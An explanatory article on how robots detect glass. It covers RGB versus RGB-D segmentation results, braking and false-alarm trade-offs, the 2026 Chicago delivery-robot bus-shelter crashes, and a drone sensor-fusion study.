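An RGB-D camera records both colour and depth, so a robot's glass detector could use both. In *RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation*, Amasiatu and Ameen tested whether adding depth helps. They trained two versions of the same small network on 2,040 indoor images. One received only colour, and the other also received the camera's uncorrected depth as a fourth channel.

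On 609 test images, the colour version reached an IoU of 0.711 for glass and found 83.8% of the glass pixels, compared with 0.698 and 80.7% for the version with depth. The differences are small, and each version had only one final training run. On the images the researchers used to select the networks, the version with depth had scored slightly higher.

They then drove a Pioneer P3-DX robot towards glass partitions in a laboratory. The robot stopped if the network marked at least a set share of the central third of the image as glass, and the researchers varied that share from 30% to 60%. A separate safety stop, based on measured distance, remained active throughout.

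The colour version triggered a glass stop in all five of its runs towards glass. The version with depth did so in three of five, and the safety stop ended the other two before contact. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If two misses occurred at random among the ten runs, both would be in runs of the version with depth 22% of the time. Both misses also occurred at the stricter thresholds, 40% and 60%, which the researchers tried only once each per version.

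The safety stop's success here does not show that it works on glass in general. The stop needs a valid short distance, perhaps from a frame or a dirty patch, and a clean pane may not provide one.

Depth can help if a network processes it differently. *Leveraging RGB-D Data with Cross-Modal Context Mining for Glass Surface Detection* (2022) presents a network that processes colour and depth separately before combining them, and uses missing depth as a sign of glass. The network reached an IoU of 0.742 on the paper's own dataset, which Amasiatu and Ameen also used, and did worse when the researchers removed the depth branch. This suggests that Amasiatu and Ameen's simple way of adding depth explains at least part of their result.

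A colour network has since done better on the same dataset, reaching an IoU of 0.812 without a depth sensor. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Glass Surface Detection Grounded in 3D Visual Geometry*, start from VGGT, which normally reconstructs the scene behind a pane and leaves out the glass. To train the network, they correct VGGT's depth by interpolating across each pane from the surfaces around it, and they also teach the network to mark the glass.

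The network takes 117 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the robot in the braking example would travel 26 cm in that time. The network can also fail when the glass is so close that the image shows little else. A robot approaching a pane therefore shouldn't drop an earlier detection just because the network stops detecting the glass.

These segmentation scores also don't measure the distance to the glass. A wide glass wall can fill much of the image from far away, so a robot that stops whenever it detects enough glass may stop many metres too early. To use the detection for braking, the robot needs to measure the distance to the frame around the glass, or to the pane itself using radar or another sensor that detects it.

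### What a robot should do about a glass alarm

The obvious response to an alarm is to stop. Amasiatu and Ameen argue that missing a pane is worse than stopping unnecessarily, and neither network raised a false alarm in their ten runs without glass. Ten runs are weak evidence, however, because a detector that raised a false alarm in one run out of four on average would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without one.

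In the trials of Weerakoon and colleagues, false alarms were a serious problem because they made the robot freeze, which may have been safe but kept it from doing its job. TransLab mistook an open door for a closed one, so the robot froze in front of it. In most of the trials with networks that search colour images for glass, the robot froze because the network had marked free space as glass.

A rare hazard can make most alarms false even when the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose one approach in 100 leads to a pane, and the detector raises an alarm for 95% of panes and 5% of open paths. In 1,000 approaches, it raises about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Stopping for every alarm is worthwhile if

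chance that the alarm is correct × cost of a collision > chance that it is false × cost of a stop.

Here a collision must be more than about five times as bad as a false stop. A collision that breaks a glass door easily meets that condition if a false stop lasts a few seconds. The comparison is less clear if someone has to come and restart the robot, or if it stops where it blocks an emergency exit.

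Slowing down first reduces the time lost to false alarms. Suppose the robot has an ultrasonic sensor that reliably detects glass from half a metre. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, it can stop within that distance from 0.94 m/s. Driving 3 m at this speed takes about two seconds longer than at full speed, if we ignore the time spent changing speed. For the 60 alarms in the example, the delay totals about two minutes. If the robot instead stopped for 30 seconds each time while an operator checked the image, it would lose half an hour.

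This check works only if the second sensor responds to glass. If an RGB-D camera measures open space there, the alarm may still be correct. If the ultrasonic sensor might miss a slanted pane, the robot shouldn't resume full speed just because there is no echo, but should stay slow or take another route.

Requiring several alarms in a row is another way to reduce false stops, but it delays the correct ones. If a camera takes ten images a second and the robot waits for three alarms in a row, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first. At 2.24 m/s, the robot travels another 45 cm in that time. Waiting may also prevent few false stops, since a reflection that causes a false alarm in one image may still be there in the next two.

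Once the robot has detected a pane of glass, the pane needs to stay on its map. If the software stores the glass in the same cells as ordinary depth readings, later false readings can erase it. Storing glass in a separate layer that the depth camera can't clear avoids this. The robot then needs another way to remove old entries, or the map will still show a glass door blocking its route after someone opens it.

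## Reports from robots in service

In March 2026, two food delivery robots in Chicago, one from Serve Robotics and the other from Coco Robotics, each broke a glass bus shelter within three days. Both companies later told newspapers what they thought had gone wrong, but their explanations don't include a depth map or an uncertainty value from either robot.

### The two crashes

The Serve robot, called Nasir, went through a panel of a shelter near Racine and Grand avenues in West Town. News reports give different dates for the crash, but *Popular Science* gives Monday 23 March, and CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town* also places it one day before Coco's crash on Tuesday.

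The evidence better supports Sunday 22 March than Monday 23 March as the date of the crash. Bayard Elfvin, whose company's security camera recorded the crash, dated it to Sunday morning, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Viral videos show Chicago delivery robots after shattering glass* names a man who filmed the robot among the broken glass that day. The Monday date may come from a clip posted on 23 March, which had 3.6 million views by the next afternoon, according to Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass* (2026).

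The Coco robot crashed near North Avenue and Larrabee Street in Old Town just before 4 p.m. on Tuesday 24 March. A later newspaper article, reprinted as GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), gives about 4 p.m. for the Serve crash and 8:30 a.m. for Coco's, so the two times are probably swapped. It also reports cloudy weather and about 2°C at both times. If the reporter looked up the weather for the swapped times, the light during the crashes may have been different, which matters because Coco partly blames the light.

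Popular Science reports that the videos show the Serve robot driving almost halfway past the shelter, then suddenly turning into it. The robot's planning software could have made that turn because the shelter was mistaken for open space or because the robot's estimated position was wrong. Nobody was injured in either crash. Coco says its robots have a top speed of about 5 miles per hour, the speed assumed in the earlier braking example, but the reports don't give either robot's speed at impact.

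### Serve's explanation

Serve's robots largely drive themselves, and people step in remotely when necessary. In an article that GRASP Lab reprinted, Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, said the robots use three internal sensors and multiple cameras, so if one fails, the others usually catch the failure. In this crash, he said, all three sensors failed at once, and video from the robot showed that the glass was difficult to see. He didn't say whether a remote operator was involved.

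He also didn't name the sensor types, so it isn't clear whether the cameras are among the three. According to NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, Serve's third-generation robots process video on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin computers. These computers can run a depth network, but that doesn't mean Nasir used one.

*Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (Chicago Sun-Times, 2026) reports Serve's April statement that all three sensor systems missed the glass wall. This could describe several faults. The sensors may have returned no distance, and the software may have treated the missing data as free space. The sensors may have given a false reading by measuring the distance to something behind the glass. Or one sensor may have picked up a weak signal from the pane that the software discarded. Engineers would need the recorded sensor data and the robot's map to tell which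 fault occurred and whether any uncertainty value rose before the impact.

Like the cameras, a laser scanner would plausibly miss the pane. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that laser light may pass through glass and leave the obstacle off the map. They built a mapping system to restore such panes and tested it on more than 2 km of robot travel through nine building-scale scenes. The version with a panoramic camera recovered 85% of the glass.

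Adding sensors protects a robot much less if they all fail on the same panes. Suppose each of three sensors misses one pane in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same pane once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

But suppose one pane in 200 is so clean that none of the three sensors can detect it. Then all three fail together on at least one pane in 200, which is 5,000 times as often as before, even though each sensor alone is no less reliable.

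Serve has since changed how its software interprets glass and made its robots slow down near bus shelters. Slowing down can work even when the robot doesn't detect the pane, provided the robot has the shelters' locations, but the change doesn't cover shop windows or glass doors elsewhere on the route.

### Coco's explanation

Coco's robots carry laser sensors and cameras that cover all directions, and a person always monitors them remotely. In the article that GRASP Lab reprinted, Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, attributed the crash to muted light, which made the shelter's glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and to a remote operator's decision to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter.

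Hansen added that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". This fits the first cause he gave if the sensors were working normally but couldn't detect clear glass in that light. He didn't say whether the operator was controlling the wheels directly or only choosing a route, or whether the robot's software could have overruled the decision.

The operator may have made the same mistake as the depth networks in the earlier tests. The pavement is visible through a clear pane, so a person looking at a video image has to find the glass from the same faint clues as the networks. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, "regardless of perceived visibility", which suggests that the way had looked clear.

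Some people online suspected that the crash was instead caused by Coco's new system for working out a robot's position from camera images, which the company had announced less than two weeks earlier. A company spokesperson told Popular Science that the root cause had nothing to do with locating the robot.

### Causes inferred by outsiders

Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested that the season was a factor. Dirt and snow collect on shelters in winter and make the glass easier to detect, and rain then washes it clean. This fits how stereo matching works, since dirt on a pane is one of the few things that have the pane's own disparity. But Kumar was commenting on news reports and was guessing.

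In The Food Institute's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters*, Ashish Deelip Ghatge, a robotics engineer at another company, says that a laser passes through glass or glances off it, and that stereo cameras need surface texture, which clear glass lacks. The lack of texture explains how a camera could fail to measure the pane. He doesn't mention the more deceptive case, in which the cameras find plenty of texture behind the pane and measure the distance to that instead. Either could have happened in Chicago, and his account is too general to show which.

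The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has an entry for each crash. *Incident 1567* (2026) lists object detection and sensor fusion (combining readings from several sensors) among the systems allegedly implicated in the Serve crash, and *Incident 1568* (2026) lists perception and autonomous navigation for the Coco crash. The database's editors created both entries on 4 July, each from a single news article. The Coco entry still describes the company as investigating the cause, although Hansen had mentioned the operator's decision two months earlier. The lists can help readers find similar incidents, but they aren't the results of an investigation.

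An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) goes further, attributing crashes in Chicago and Valence to failures in the robots' "AI navigation systems". That description fits the Coco crash poorly if a person chose the route. None of these accounts provides evidence that a depth network, or a misleadingly low uncertainty estimate, caused either crash.

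### The University of Pennsylvania study

The article with Kumar's comments also mentions a study he co-wrote at his university as a possible source of solutions. The study, *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025), describes the 280 g drone mentioned earlier, which carries a time-of-flight camera and an ultrasonic sensor.

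As with a lidar, only light that strikes the pane at a right angle returns straight to the camera, where it produces a small bright speckle at the correct distance. The program uses the ultrasonic sensor to remove depth readings from behind the glass. If the pane is 2 m away and a cupboard is 3 m away, the sensor measures about 2 m and the program deletes the cupboard's readings, leaving those pixels empty. It then looks for a round speckle surrounded by empty pixels and fills the empty region with the speckle's distance, adjusted for the tilt of the pane.

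The table gives results from tests with a single pane and tests in larger spaces. The last column is the intersection over union of the filled region and the glass.

| Test | Speckles found | Detections that were correct | Overlap with the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pane, head-on, nothing behind it | 96.0% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| One pane, head-on, objects behind it | 79.6% | 92.1% | 74.7% |
| One pane, 5-degree angle, objects behind it | 41.3% | 100% | 41.8% |
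| Autonomous flight in a mock glass room | 72.3% | 92.9% | 64.4% |
| Hallway with large panes on one side | 62.0% | 82.6% | 55.7% |
| Building floor with a glass-walled centre | 50.4% | 91.2% | 48.4% |

Without the ultrasonic sensor, the overlap in the second test fell from 74.7% to 40.4%. The sensor couldn't remove objects within about 10 cm of the glass, and these objects hid seven panes on the building floor. Stickers were also a problem because they prevented the camera from recording a speckle. Dirt may therefore make a pane easier for an ordinary camera to detect but harder for this method.

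A robot that steers into a shelter, as Serve's did, could meet the glass at an angle that puts the speckle outside the camera's image. The camera's view is 56 degrees wide, so this happens when the pane is turned more than 28 degrees from head-on. The program also normally runs twice a second to leave computing power for flight, and a delivery robot moving at 5 miles per hour would travel 1.1 m between updates. At the program's maximum of ten updates a second, the robot would travel 22 cm.

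Hopkins and colleagues tested how well the drone detects and maps glass. They didn't test a delivery robot or the uncertainty of a depth network, and they didn't measure how often the drone avoided a pane. The study therefore offers a possible remedy for robots that miss glass, but no evidence about why the two robots in Chicago missed it.

### Incident counts

The two crashes show that robots in service sometimes hit glass, but they are too few to estimate how often. Coco said that its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Even if that count is complete, one crash in a million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles.

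Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to glass. One crash in a million miles would mean one per million encounters if Coco's robots came close to a glass panel once per mile, but one per 10,000 if they did so once every 100 miles. In its statements on the crash, the company hasn't said how often its robots come close to glass panels.

The counts also vary by source. The two companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to The Spokesman-Review. The organiser of a petition against the robots claims to have received hundreds of reports, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. In the same article, Serve claims to have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident, but one resident said he had needed stitches after tripping over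 a Serve robot in the autumn. Serve disputed that he had visible injuries but later processed a claim for him.

News outlets are also much more likely to report a shattered shelter on a busy street than a robot that bumps into a pane without breaking it, and near misses may never be reported publicly.

### Warnings to drone pilots

Drone manufacturers list in their manuals the surfaces that their vision systems handle badly. DJI tells pilots of its Mini 4 Pro not to fly close to reflective surfaces such as water or snow, since these may limit the vision system. For the older Mini 3 Pro, AskManual's *What are the Vision System limitations I should be aware of*, an automatic summary of the manual, lists surfaces that are transparent, highly reflective, single-coloured or without clear texture. It also gives a light range of 10 to 40,000 lux, and bright sunlight can exceed the upper limit.

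Much of this advice is about surfaces that the drone views through its downward-facing cameras. The advice is good evidence that plain and transparent surfaces cause problems for camera-based systems, but less direct evidence about a glass wall in the flight path. The warnings also don't include the size of the errors or whether the software detects them.

Pilots can find such warnings hard to apply. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, discusses a drone that hovered low over water. The drone's manual warned that the vision system may not work over highly reflective surfaces, but also said that the infrared sensors can only avoid "reflective" obstacles. CHIRP's advisory board found this confusing. The two statements are compatible because the infrared sensors need a surface that scatters light back towards them, such as a matt wall rather than calm water.

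The board thought the pilot should have switched off the downward vision system while hovering so low over water. This requires the pilot to recognise the surface before the system makes a mistake. DJI's *Phantom 4 Series Disclaimer and Safety Guidelines*, written for an earlier drone, likewise describes obstacle avoidance as an aid to the pilot's judgement and not a replacement for it. A self-driving delivery robot has no pilot, so its developers have to build the precaution into its software, as Serve did for bus shelters.
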